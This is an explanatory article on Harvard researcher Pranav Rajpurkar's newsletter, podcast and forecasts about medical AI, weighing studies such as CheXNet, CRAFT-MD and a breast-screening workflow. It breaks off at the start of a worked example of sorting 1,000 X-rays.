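# Pranav Rajpurkar's public communication on medical AI: newsletter, podcast and commentary

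## Rajpurkar's newsletter, podcast and other public channels

Pranav Rajpurkar is a computer scientist and associate professor at Harvard University, where he runs a laboratory and builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems that interpret medical images. He earned three degrees at Stanford University, the last a PhD in 2021 under the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, before joining Harvard. His undergraduate thesis was on self-driving cars, and he moved to medicine during his PhD. On his website, he highlights his work from that period on software that detects irregular heartbeats in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and reads chest X-rays at the level of experienced doctors. In 2024 he co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI. He also writes and talks about medical AI for people outside his laboratory through a newsletter called Doctor Penguin, a podcast,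 online courses, interviews and an essay in The New York Times.

In public, he often discusses who makes the decision after a computer has read a scan. *Assistive AI* advises a doctor, who then decides. For instance, the software might draw a box round a suspicious spot on a mammogram, leaving the radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, to judge whether the woman needs more tests. *Autonomous AI* produces a diagnosis or decision that takes effect without a doctor reviewing that case. Systems in Europe already clear normal chest X-rays this way, according to Doctor Penguin's *Week 255*.

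*Generalist medical AI* means one system that can do the full range of a doctor's interpretive tasks, whereas a narrow tool does one. Doctor Penguin's *Week 260* includes two systems that differ in breadth. ATTRACTnet estimates a patient's risk of a single heart disease. EchoPrime, trained on more than 12 million pairs of heart-ultrasound videos and written reports, drafts every section of a heart-ultrasound report. It is much broader than ATTRACTnet but still handles only one kind of scan. Generalist systems could be assistive or autonomous, so a forecast that they are coming does not settle whether they should work without a doctor.

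### The Doctor Penguin newsletter

Doctor Penguin is a free email newsletter that summarises new research papers on medical AI, usually four to an issue. Recent issues are signed by Emma Chen, Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who has written popular books about AI in medicine. Rajpurkar calls himself the newsletter's co-editor, as does the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in its biography *Pranav Rajpurkar, PhD*. Neither describes him as a founder. His website lists the newsletter under "Past", next to the podcast and his old courses, although his name still appeared at the foot of new issues in 2026.

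The editors number their issues by week and have passed 260. They moved to the publishing platform Substack around issue 200. A notice of the move heads Doctor Penguin's *Week 195* and was still there in Doctor Penguin's *Week 206*. The issues no longer come out every week. Reletter's directory entry *Doctor Penguin Weekly* gives the frequency as weekly, but the four latest issues it lists, Weeks 260 to 263, came out about a month apart. The dates of the papers covered also suggest a pace slower than one issue a week. Week 260 covers a study that appeared online in mid-November 2025, and Doctor Penguin's *Week 266*, from spring 2026, covers one that ran until April 2026.

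At its slower pace, Doctor Penguin covers four papers a month, far fewer than are published in medical AI. Readers who rely on it therefore depend heavily on which papers the editors choose and how faithfully they summarize each one.

### The breast-screening study in Week 260

An item in Doctor Penguin describes the medical problem, what the researchers built and the main numbers in one or two paragraphs, ending with a sentence on why the result matters and a link to the paper. The third item in Week 260 is typical. The editors first explain that in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, which can leave cancers undetected, especially in dense breast tissue. They then describe a test of an AI screening workflow in four states. They write that the researchers compared 208,891 exams under the AI workflow with 370,692 under standard care, and found that the rate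 of cancer detection was 21.6% higher with AI, while the rate of women called back for more tests was only 5.7% higher.

The original paper is *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Health. The workflow has two stages, both assistive AI in the terms above. First, software made by the company DeepHealth rates each mammogram on a four-level scale of suspicion and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist reads the exam with that information in view. Second, if the radiologist sees nothing worrying but the software's score is above a set threshold, a breast-imaging specialist reviews the exam. A specialist who agrees with the software takes the case back to the first radiologist, who makes the final decision. About 8% of exams (16,763) went to a specialist.

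The editors' figures match the paper. They are all relative changes, however, and the absolute numbers are easier to judge:

| Measure | Standard care | AI workflow | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.59 | 5.58 | +21.6% |
| Women called back per 100 exams | 10.6 | 11.1 | +5.7% |
| Cancers found per 100 women called back | 4.35 | 5.01 | +15.0% |

The workflow was associated with roughly one more cancer found and six more women called back per 1,000 women. Standard care found one cancer for about every 23 callbacks, so six callbacks for each additional cancer is a good ratio. On this point, the result looks better in the fuller numbers than in the summary.

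The more serious omission in Week 260 is the study's design. Louis and colleagues compared two periods at the same clinics, but a reader could easily assume that the two groups of women were screened at the same time. The standard-care exams date from September 2021 to May 2022, and the AI exams from August to December 2022, after a two-month learning period. Anything else that changed between those periods, or that differs between autumn and spring, could account for part of the difference in results. Louis and colleagues narrowed the possibilities considerably by including only radiologists who had read enough exams in both periods and by adjusting for age, race and ethnicity, breast density and the individual radiologist. The adjusted gain was 1.29 cancers per 1,000 exams, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 2.23, so an increase looks well supported but its size is much less certain.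 They acknowledge that their method, unlike a randomised trial, cannot rule out unknown differences between the groups.

They did not run a double-blind trial because radiologists cannot use the software without knowing it. But researchers can randomly assign women to AI or standard reading without blinding the radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial, which the paper cites, was randomised.

The editors conclude that the approach "substantially improved early cancer detection", but the data don't show that the cancers were caught early. Louis and colleagues did not have enough follow-up to report the cancers' stage or how many cancers each workflow missed. Their count also includes ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women would never cause harm. They cite earlier work in which DeepHealth staff found a similar mix of invasive cancers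 with and without the AI workflow. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether fewer women will die.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the extra specialist. Week 260 describes both stages, so an attentive reader could work this out. Louis and colleagues cite an older American estimate that having a second radiologist read every exam raises detection by 11%, about half the increase they found. Their own workflow needed a second reading for only 8% of exams. The comparison favours the AI, but the figures come from different clinics and decades.

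Then there is the money. DeepHealth sells the software. Seven of the nine authors work for the company or own shares in it, and the other two are consultants to it. The study had no external funding, and neither the data nor the code is open to outsiders. The editors mention none of this, and DeepHealth's name does not appear in their summary at all. A company's study can be right, and this one is large, peer-reviewed and frank about its limits. But no independent group can rerun the analysis, and a doctor deciding whether to buy such a system would want to know that before reading about the 34,000 additional cancers it might find each year. (That figure also comes from the paper. It assumes that 80% of the country's 43 million annual mammograms are for screening, and that every clinic would see the same gain.)

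The summary is mostly fair on race. Detection rose by 20% to 23% in every group the study examined. The share of callbacks that turned out to be cancer also rose in every group, but the rise was not statistically significant among Black and Hispanic women, and the study was not large enough to determine whether it was real for them.

### Editorial comment and negative results

None of the four items in Week 260 mentions a weakness in the study it covers, though one says that the comparison was with "historical controls", a detail missing from the breast-screening item. Other issues of the newsletter are more critical. Of the 20 items in Weeks 252, 255, 260, 264 and 266, two report at length that an AI system did badly, four summarise opinion or review articles, and most of the rest describe systems that matched or beat a doctor or an older method.

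Doctor Penguin's *Week 264* contains the sharper of the two negative items. Researchers gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, 60 written clinical cases with the relevant facts already gathered and asked how urgently each patient needed care. It rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but failed when the danger was that the patient was getting worse. In worsening asthma, it identified the rising carbon dioxide but then explained it away. A safeguard for suicidal patients activated less reliably when patients named a method than when they did not.

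The other is in Week 252, where Doctor Penguin covered a test of "multi-agent" systems, in which several AI models divide the work of a diagnosis. Using 2,400 real cases of abdominal illness, the researchers assembled one system from the best available model for each subtask. It reached the right diagnosis 67.7% of the time, against 77.4% for the best of the other combinations, and it invented test results in almost 14% of cases. The editors conclude that hospitals need to validate the whole system, not just its components.

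Critical work also appears outside those five issues, too often to be an accident. In Week 251, Chen, Rajpurkar and Topol covered a paper that concluded that the American database of device failures is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Doctor Penguin's Week 202 led with image generators, two of which drew surgeons as white men more than 98% of the time.

The editors rarely comment explicitly, and when they do, they tend towards caution. Week 266 of Doctor Penguin covers SymptomAI, a chatbot that researchers offered to nearly 14,000 people through the Fitbit app. Its diagnoses were significantly more accurate than those of doctors who reviewed the same conversations. The editors add that the doctors were working from the chatbot's transcripts and might have learned more by asking the questions themselves. This objection is right, and it considerably weakens the headline result.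 In the ChatGPT Health item, the editors warn that the error rate could be higher outside the study, because real people leave out symptoms that a written case includes. Their summary of the breast-screening study has no such caveat and would have been much more useful with one.

The editors also cover their own work. The last item in Week 255 summarises an article in which Rajpurkar and Topol argue that AI and radiologists should do different parts of the job instead of judging the same case together. Doctor Penguin describes both men in the third person and does not mention that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company. Only the signatures at the bottom identify them as the newsletter's editors. Week 252 gives the same treatment to an article in which Topol and the psychiatrist John Torous warn against hype. They argue that a trial comparing a therapy chatbot with a waiting list provides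 only preliminary evidence, and that AI which cannot take on legal liability still needs a human professional in charge. The practice is therefore not simply self-promotion, but the editors could easily add a line of disclosure.

### The AI Health Podcast

From 2020 to 2022, Rajpurkar hosted *The AI Health Podcast* with Adriel Saporta, a machine-learning researcher. Oishi Banerjee and Marc Robbins produced the podcast, which ran for 41 episodes. Episodes came out weekly in May 2021 and every two weeks after a break that summer. The last episode, with the Harvard geneticist George Church, is from July 2022.

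The guests came from the business of medical AI as much as from the science. Of the last 20 episodes Rajpurkar and Saporta released, ten have a health company or an investment firm in the title, and three of those are explicitly about investing. Most of the other ten feature academics, including the economist Susan Athey and Isaac Kohane, who works on medical data at Harvard. The hosts also interviewed a technology journalist and the head of the National Institute of Mental Health.

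A May 2021 episode, *The FDA's Bakul Patel on Regulating AI Medical Devices*, was devoted to regulation. Patel then directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Before the interview, the hosts spent nearly nine of the episode's 50 minutes explaining the agency's "premarket pathways", the routes by which a company gets permission to sell a device. Rajpurkar and colleagues then discussed with Patel how the agency approves AI systems, how it was changing to keep up with the market, and whether the benefits would reach patients fairly.

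In the second-to-last episode, in July 2022, Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan discussed how hospitals deploy models after approval and evaluate whether they work there. Judging by the titles, the programme spent considerably more time on building and funding medical AI than on evaluating it.

### Who each channel reaches

The New York Times essay is the piece of Rajpurkar's own writing most directly aimed at the general public. He says it is about the failures of collaboration between doctors and AI. He also lists appearances on CBS and NPR and in the Financial Times.

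Doctor Penguin is open to anyone but is written at a specialist's level. Week 260 explains that the inferior vena cava is a large vein, but not what "multiple instance learning" or "k-nearest neighbor probing" means. It also gives results as an AUC without defining the term. (AUC is a score for how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) People who build these systems and doctors who keep up with the research will be able to follow it, but most patients will not.

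The podcast was less demanding, though its description lists "entrepreneurs, investors and scientists" as guests. Its hosts kept in touch with listeners on Twitter. Rajpurkar has also given interviews on other people's programmes, including a 73-minute episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, *Dr. Pranav Rajpurkar on AI and Radiology* (2023). He says more than 84,000 students have taken his courses on AI and medicine through Coursera, Harvard and elsewhere, but he gives no audience figures for his other channels.

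## His forecasts of what medical AI will be able to do

Rajpurkar has made public claims about what medical AI can do since at least July 2017, when he was a PhD student at Stanford and reported software that matched cardiologists at detecting abnormal heart rhythms. That November he and his colleagues presented the program CheXNet, which interviewers were still asking him about in 2023. His later predictions cover whole radiology reports, conversations about images and systems as versatile as a doctor. Some have come true, and some are difficult to test because of the conditions he attached.

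### CheXNet and its critics

CheXNet began as a student exercise. In autumn 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. In the January 2023 interview *Dr. Pranav Rajpurkar on AI and Radiology*, Rajpurkar recalled writing some starter code over a weekend and asking six students to predict diseases from the images. They beat the NIH's results within two days. The team then picked one disease, pneumonia, and compared the software with radiologists.

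*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a single frontal X-ray. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience read the same 420 test images. The team scored every reader by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are correct and recall (R) is the share of pneumonia cases the reader catches. A reader must do well on both to score highly. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference, though the best radiologist scored 0.442.

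However, the study had no independent record of who had pneumonia. The team scored CheXNet by its average agreement with the four radiologists, and each radiologist by average agreement with the other three and CheXNet. CheXNet agreed with the group more than most of the radiologists did, but that doesn't mean it was right about the patients more often. The low scores suggest that experienced radiologists often disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray.

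The publicity went beyond the data. Kubota (2017) announced on Stanford's behalf, in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, that the software outperformed expert radiologists working alone. Andrew Ng, Rajpurkar's adviser and a co-author, asked on Twitter, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" Rajpurkar told his interviewers that this was "a very fair question" and that it had started a debate about whether the data supported the claim.

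Critics replied that doctors diagnose pneumonia from several kinds of evidence, not only X-rays. According to Practical Patient Care, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner thought that the Stanford team had been careful to write about detecting pneumonia on X-rays, but that Ng should have known better than to tweet about diagnosing it.

The dataset's labels were also a problem. The NIH had produced them by running text-mining software over radiologists' written reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner looked at some of the images himself and found that the labels did not always match them. The radiology news site AuntMinnie quoted his conclusion that the labels' positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct, was "typically quite low".

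Rajpurkar answers that such labels are good enough for training a model but not for testing one, which needs several radiologists to read each image. This is a fair defence of the main 2017 result, because the team compared CheXNet with the radiologists' own readings, not with the NIH labels. The labels are a bigger problem for the paper's other claim, that CheXNet beat earlier software on all 14 diseases in the dataset.

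A year later, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested a successor, CheXNeXt, on all 14 findings. This time three chest specialists read the 420 test images, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The software was compared with nine other radiologists, three of them still in training. CheXNeXt had a significantly higher AUC than the radiologists for one finding, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and a significantly lower one for three: enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia. Its AUC for emphysema was 0.704, compared with 0.911 for the radiologists. There was no significant difference for the other ten findings.

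Pneumonia was among those ten. CheXNeXt scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125. The better-designed study therefore did not confirm the claim that had made CheXNet famous, that software beat radiologists at detecting pneumonia. In the 2023 interview, Rajpurkar said the follow-up showed that the software did as well as radiologists "across all of these different pathologies", but it was clearly worse on three of them.

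### Whole reports and conversations about images

By 2023 Rajpurkar wanted software to write the radiologist's entire report. A report gives an abnormality's location, its severity and the radiologist's degree of certainty, all of which a list of diseases marked present or absent leaves out.

He saw CheXzero, a recent model from his laboratory, as a route to this. It learns from X-rays paired with the reports doctors have already written, so nobody has to label the training images. During training, the model learns to judge whether a report matches an image. To check for fluid around the lungs, researchers give it two short statements, one that there is fluid and one that there is not, and see which better matches the X-ray. Rajpurkar said CheXzero was about as good as radiologists, though the best models trained on labelled images still did better.

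Asked whether software would be able to produce a report from an image, Rajpurkar said "absolutely yes" and that it would happen "in the next few years". He hoped the reports would be indistinguishable from a radiologist's or even more useful to the doctor reading them. He also predicted that clinicians would be able to discuss an image with a model within five years, that is, by January 2028.

The prediction about conversation has already come true. General-purpose language models now accept medical images and answer questions about them. All seven models tested in *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) can do this, including a free one with only 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The models may not interpret the images well, but Rajpurkar's forecast did not specify how well they would need to.

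His forecast about reports applied only if the task was well defined and the software had all the information the doctor had, including the reason for the scan and the patient's earlier scans. He pointed out that hospital databases often fail to link these records. The conditions are reasonable, but they make the forecast hard to refute, because he could blame almost any failure on missing data.

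He made two other predictions that nobody can check yet. When the hosts asked whether machine learning would reduce healthcare costs, he answered only "Yes." He also hoped that hospitals would come to use free, open-source tools instead of commercial products, though he co-founded a company himself the following year.

### Whether AI will replace doctors

The hosts also brought up Ng's tweet and asked whether doctors should think seriously about being replaced in the long term. Rajpurkar separated what the tool can do from how doctors interact with it. He expects a machine to make any well-defined decision "really well" once it has the same information as the clinician. He expects doctors to spend more of their time on conversations with patients and on information that no database contains.

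The distinction is useful because a test score measures only capability. But it also lets Rajpurkar predict rapid progress without saying how many doctors a hospital will need. Radiologists spend much of their day reading scans. If software did most of that work, the specialty could shrink even if the remaining radiologists had plenty to do.

Nine years after Ng's tweet, AI companies still expect to work with radiologists. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) covers new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. If they do, hospitals might eventually hire fewer radiologists.

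### Generalist AI and the end of missed disease

In December 2023, Rajpurkar discussed generalist medical AI on a podcast run by the venture capital firm a16z, arguing that researchers had so far developed medical AI one specialty at a time. According to the episode notes, Pande, Rajpurkar and colleagues' *Generalist Medical AI with Pranav Rajpurkar* (2023), a successful generalist system could support a physician "almost like a medical resident", a doctor still in specialist training. The comparison, which may be the firm's rather than his, suggests assistive AI, since residents work under supervision.

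He describes the same goal in Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?*, where he explains that a generalist model could combine scans, blood tests, genetic data and medical texts, and help with anything from a difficult diagnosis to the choice of treatment. The abstract of his February 2025 talk, *Generalist Medical AI Will See You Now*, calls such systems "a grand ambition". None of these descriptions includes a date, so they are better read as a research programme than a forecast.

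He was more specific in a Financial Times article published between 2024 and August 2025, saying he could imagine a world in which AI prevents medical errors and "no disease is missed". Taken literally, this is very unlikely. The surest way to miss nothing is to flag every scan, which would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests. Some disease is also not visible on the image. The 2017 CheXNet paper cites evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses from chest X-rays require a side view as well as a front view. A large reduction in missed disease is much more plausible, and the breast-screening study in Week 260 of Doctor Penguin offers some support for it.

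In the same article, Rajpurkar said AI was not yet "making people faster at what they do". An algorithm might find nodules on a chest X-ray, he said, but the radiologist still had 200 to 400 other things to do as part of the interpretation, and no algorithm could do those. He thought the field was "on the cusp" of solving this.

By his own account, software still could not do a radiologist's full interpretive job at least a year after he forecast complete reports "in the next few years". That forecast has since partly come true. EchoPrime, a system covered in Week 260, drafts every section of a heart-ultrasound report. To find out whether AI reports meet his higher standard, researchers would need doctors to grade human and AI reports on many kinds of scan without knowing which reports were written by AI.

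In mid-2026 it was still uncertain whether AI made radiology faster. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford professor and co-author of the CheXNet paper, is quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) as saying that algorithms for detection and triage (moving urgent scans up the queue) can "slow radiology down". Someone has to check which of their findings are real. CheXNeXt read its 420 test images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took 240 minutes, but a hospital saves that time only if nobody has to reread the images. The AI-native practices claim better results, but independent measurements of doctors' time per scan and their errors would be more convincing.

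### CRAFT-MD and the problem of asking questions

Rajpurkar's own research provides one of the better reasons for caution. He was a senior author of *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CRAFT-MD, a test of whether a language model can gather the relevant facts about a case on its own. Researchers usually test models' medical knowledge with clinical vignettes, which are written case summaries that already contain those facts.

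The model being tested plays the doctor and questions a second AI, which plays the patient and answers in everyday language from the vignette. A third AI judges whether the final diagnosis is correct, and medical experts review a sample of the conversations. The team used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from questions for the American medical licensing exam.

All four language models did worse in conversation than on written cases. Choosing from four possible answers, GPT-4 diagnosed 82.0% of the written cases correctly but only 62.7% when it had to question the patient. Without answer options, as in a real consultation, its accuracy was 48.6% on written cases and 26.4% in conversation.

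GPT-4 had difficulty partly because it had to combine scattered answers. When the researchers condensed each conversation into a single paragraph, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering only about a fifth of the accuracy it had lost. Without answer options, the summaries made no significant difference. Most of the loss probably occurred because GPT-4 never obtained the facts it needed.

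Rajpurkar told Harvard Medical School that the work revealed "a striking paradox": the models excelled at board exams but struggled with the ordinary back-and-forth of a doctor's visit. He said even the most sophisticated models' performance dropped significantly. However, the team had submitted the paper in August 2023, and GPT-4 was nearly two years old by the time the paper came out.

Newer models have not closed the gap, at least in the tests published so far. In November 2026, Ravenda and colleagues described a similar test built from 1,000 real cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient and order examinations, scans and laboratory tests for up to 50 turns. Every model did significantly worse than when it received the whole case at once. The table compares four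 of their seven models with GPT-4.

| Study and model | Correct with the full case | Correct when it had to ask | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues: GPT-4, four options | 82.0% | 62.7% | 19.3 |
| Johri and colleagues: GPT-4, no options | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 |
| Ravenda and colleagues: GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| Ravenda and colleagues: Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |
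| Ravenda and colleagues: GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| Ravenda and colleagues: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 |

The larger losses do not mean newer models are worse at taking a history. The two studies used different cases, and Ravenda and colleagues counted partly correct diagnoses as successes. Their full-case version also included every test result, some of which may almost give away the diagnosis.

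Ravenda and colleagues also tested where the models go wrong. They took the conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner, removed its diagnoses and asked the other models to diagnose from the transcripts. Every model improved. Llama 4 Scout went from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM. This is good evidence that the weaker models were held back mainly by their questions. But all of them remained well below their scores when given the full case, so even the best questioner missed a lot.

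Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 board-exam questions and found that accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points when the models had to hold a conversation. Additional turns stopped helping after the first 6 to 12. Accuracy also varied by 7 to 8 points with the simulated patient's level of education, which would be a serious problem in a public service.

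There are two reasons to think the gap may not last. First, Ravenda and colleagues did not test the strongest models available in late 2026. Second, developers can train models to ask better questions. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google study, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on tens of thousands of simulated consultations. Some of the simulated patients were deliberately difficult, for example by withholding information. With these patients, the model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of cases in which it missed a warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. Liévin and colleagues also report improvements on CRAFT-MD itself.

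The training clearly helped, but the model still missed a warning sign in almost a third of difficult cases, which is a lot. The scores with difficult patients also come from the same automated grading that guided the training, so they may overstate how well the model does. Better evidence comes from clinicians who compared the trained and untrained versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases.

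These results do not show how doctors would do under the same conditions, because Ravenda and colleagues did not test doctors. Doctors who have to find the facts themselves will also miss some that a written summary would have supplied. The SymptomAI study in Week 266 of Doctor Penguin does not show how they would do either, because its doctors only read the chatbot's conversations.

### Test scores and benefit to patients

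A sceptic can accept all the favourable test results and still doubt that they matter. The sceptic would argue that software has matched radiologists on selected tasks since 2018, yet in 2026 a CheXNet co-author was still warning that such tools can slow radiologists down. Ravenda and colleagues note that in some studies language models diagnosed better than doctors but did not significantly help the doctors who used them. This problem is part of the debate over who should make the diagnosis.

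Patients may not benefit from a chatbot's medical knowledge either. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford study, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, that used scenarios describing ten medical conditions. The chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but less than 35% of the time when people described the scenarios to them in conversation. The share of correct advice on what to do, such as whether to call a doctor, fell from more than 56% to about 44%. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, concluded that AI has the medical knowledge but that people struggle to get useful advice from it. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer ones may do better. But even a model with more medical knowledge will fail if the user leaves out the important symptom and isn't prompted for it.

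Rajpurkar would probably agree with much of this. In the 2023 interview he said his laboratory was trying to make medical AI "intelligent, safe, and useful", and that these are very different directions. He argued that usefulness may depend less on intelligence than on a good interface or well-timed advice, and that developers need to get these right before they can show that AI improves patients' outcomes. He expected full reports within a few years, but thought the large changes in care were "10 or 20 years" away.

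This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes the sceptic's main point, that rising scores are not evidence that patients are better off. It also puts the test of his optimism between 2033 and 2043, though trials that follow patients could give an answer sooner. The breast-screening study, which counted cancers found in working clinics, is only a first step towards that evidence.

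## Should AI diagnose without a doctor?

Rajpurkar thinks AI's good test scores have done so little for patients because hospitals have put doctors and software to work on the same task, and the two get in each other's way. He and Topol made this argument in The New York Times on February 2, 2025, under the headline "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now".

### The New York Times essay

Rajpurkar and Topol argue for something narrower than the headline's suggestion that a machine is about to replace the physician. In the excerpts reprinted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they contrast the common expectation that doctors and AI together would be "the best of both worlds" with research in which AI did better than doctors, even those using AI. They conclude that giving doctors AI tools does not by itself improve diagnosis, partly because doctors are uneasy with AI and doubt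 its value even where it could help. Doctors therefore need to learn when to rely on the software and when to trust themselves. A companion article on Topol's Substack goes further and calls for rethinking the roles of doctors and AI. Its title, "When A.I. Alone Outperforms the Human-A.I. Partnership", describes the argument much better than the headline does.

One Substack reader wrote that the newspaper's headline had put them off. Another praised the article but thought it was "only scratching the surface", to which Topol replied, "we can only do so much with 900 words."

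In a later essay, Topol (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. If AI alone beats doctors who use AI, a hospital could remove the doctor, train the doctor, or divide the work between doctor and AI. The finding doesn't show which is best, and the 900-word piece had little room to explain how the studies worked.

### The trial of 50 physicians

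In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references and half to use the references alone. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. The graders did not know which group a doctor was in.

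The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% across three runs.

The 92% is a share of the available points, not of correct diagnoses, and many of the points were for listing evidence, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly. Goh and colleagues write that the model outperformed both groups, but the only test they report compares it with the doctors who did not have it. The size of that gap is very uncertain: 16 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training in prompting and five of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot before.

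Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because the facts of each case had already been gathered. CRAFT-MD was designed to address the same shortcoming.

The trial also doesn't show why the doctors gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that poor prompting and attachment to a first impression are both untested explanations. Doctors do sometimes benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial at the same three institutions, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher.

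### The chest X-ray experiment

The essay also relies on an experiment that MIT News attributes to MIT researchers, though Rajpurkar is one of its four authors, with Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz of MIT and Alex Moehring of the Wharton School. The latest version, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), reports on 227 radiologists recruited to read X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-rays with the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the image. The averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

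The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy and made them about 4% slower. Showing them the clinical history, however, reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4.0%. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

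This study is better evidence for the essay's argument than the GPT-4 trial, because it has many more participants and examines where the advice went wrong. Its weakness, like CheXNet's, is that it measures accuracy by agreement with other radiologists. The software also dates from 2019. A more accurate model could help radiologists more, but it would also be harder for them to improve on.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

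Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes discount valid AI findings, which he calls automation neglect, and sometimes defer too much to the AI, which he calls automation bias.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the balance between them with a formula for how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds before)

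The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The correct new estimate is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would reach only about 30%.

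Neglect cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still does better than before. Advice does harm only when it moves the radiologist too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist has already accounted for a faint shadow, an AI estimate based on that shadow adds little, but radiologists counted the shadow again. This mistake would push them the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings they did worse with AI.

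This complicates the essay's advice on training. Teaching radiologists to trust AI more would correct their neglect of its predictions but worsen the double counting. They would need to learn which predictions add new information, and that is much harder.

### Role separation

In July 2025 Rajpurkar and Topol set out their plan for dividing the work, which they call role separation, in the journal Radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that owns the journal, describes three workflows:

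- **AI first.** Software prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the scan, and software drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** Software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

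Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. For instance, software might clear normal scans, or a case's risk or complexity might determine who reads it. The two think AI-first systems need to become much better at handling a patient's records before hospitals can use them widely. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they also expect the boundaries between the workflows to "often blur". A trauma centre, for example, might use an AI-first workflow overnight and a doctor-first one when teaching.

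Of the proposed workflows, only case allocation lets AI diagnose without a doctor, and only for some patients. Rajpurkar, who co-founded a radiology AI company, told RSNA that hospitals should test the workflows in pilot programmes and share the results openly.

The X-ray experiment offers some support. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from its data that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If missing a disease was counted as harmful enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. But the calculation considered only one finding at a time, and no hospital had tried the policy.

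### A worked example with 1,000 X-rays

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 X-rays into three groups by how sure it is.

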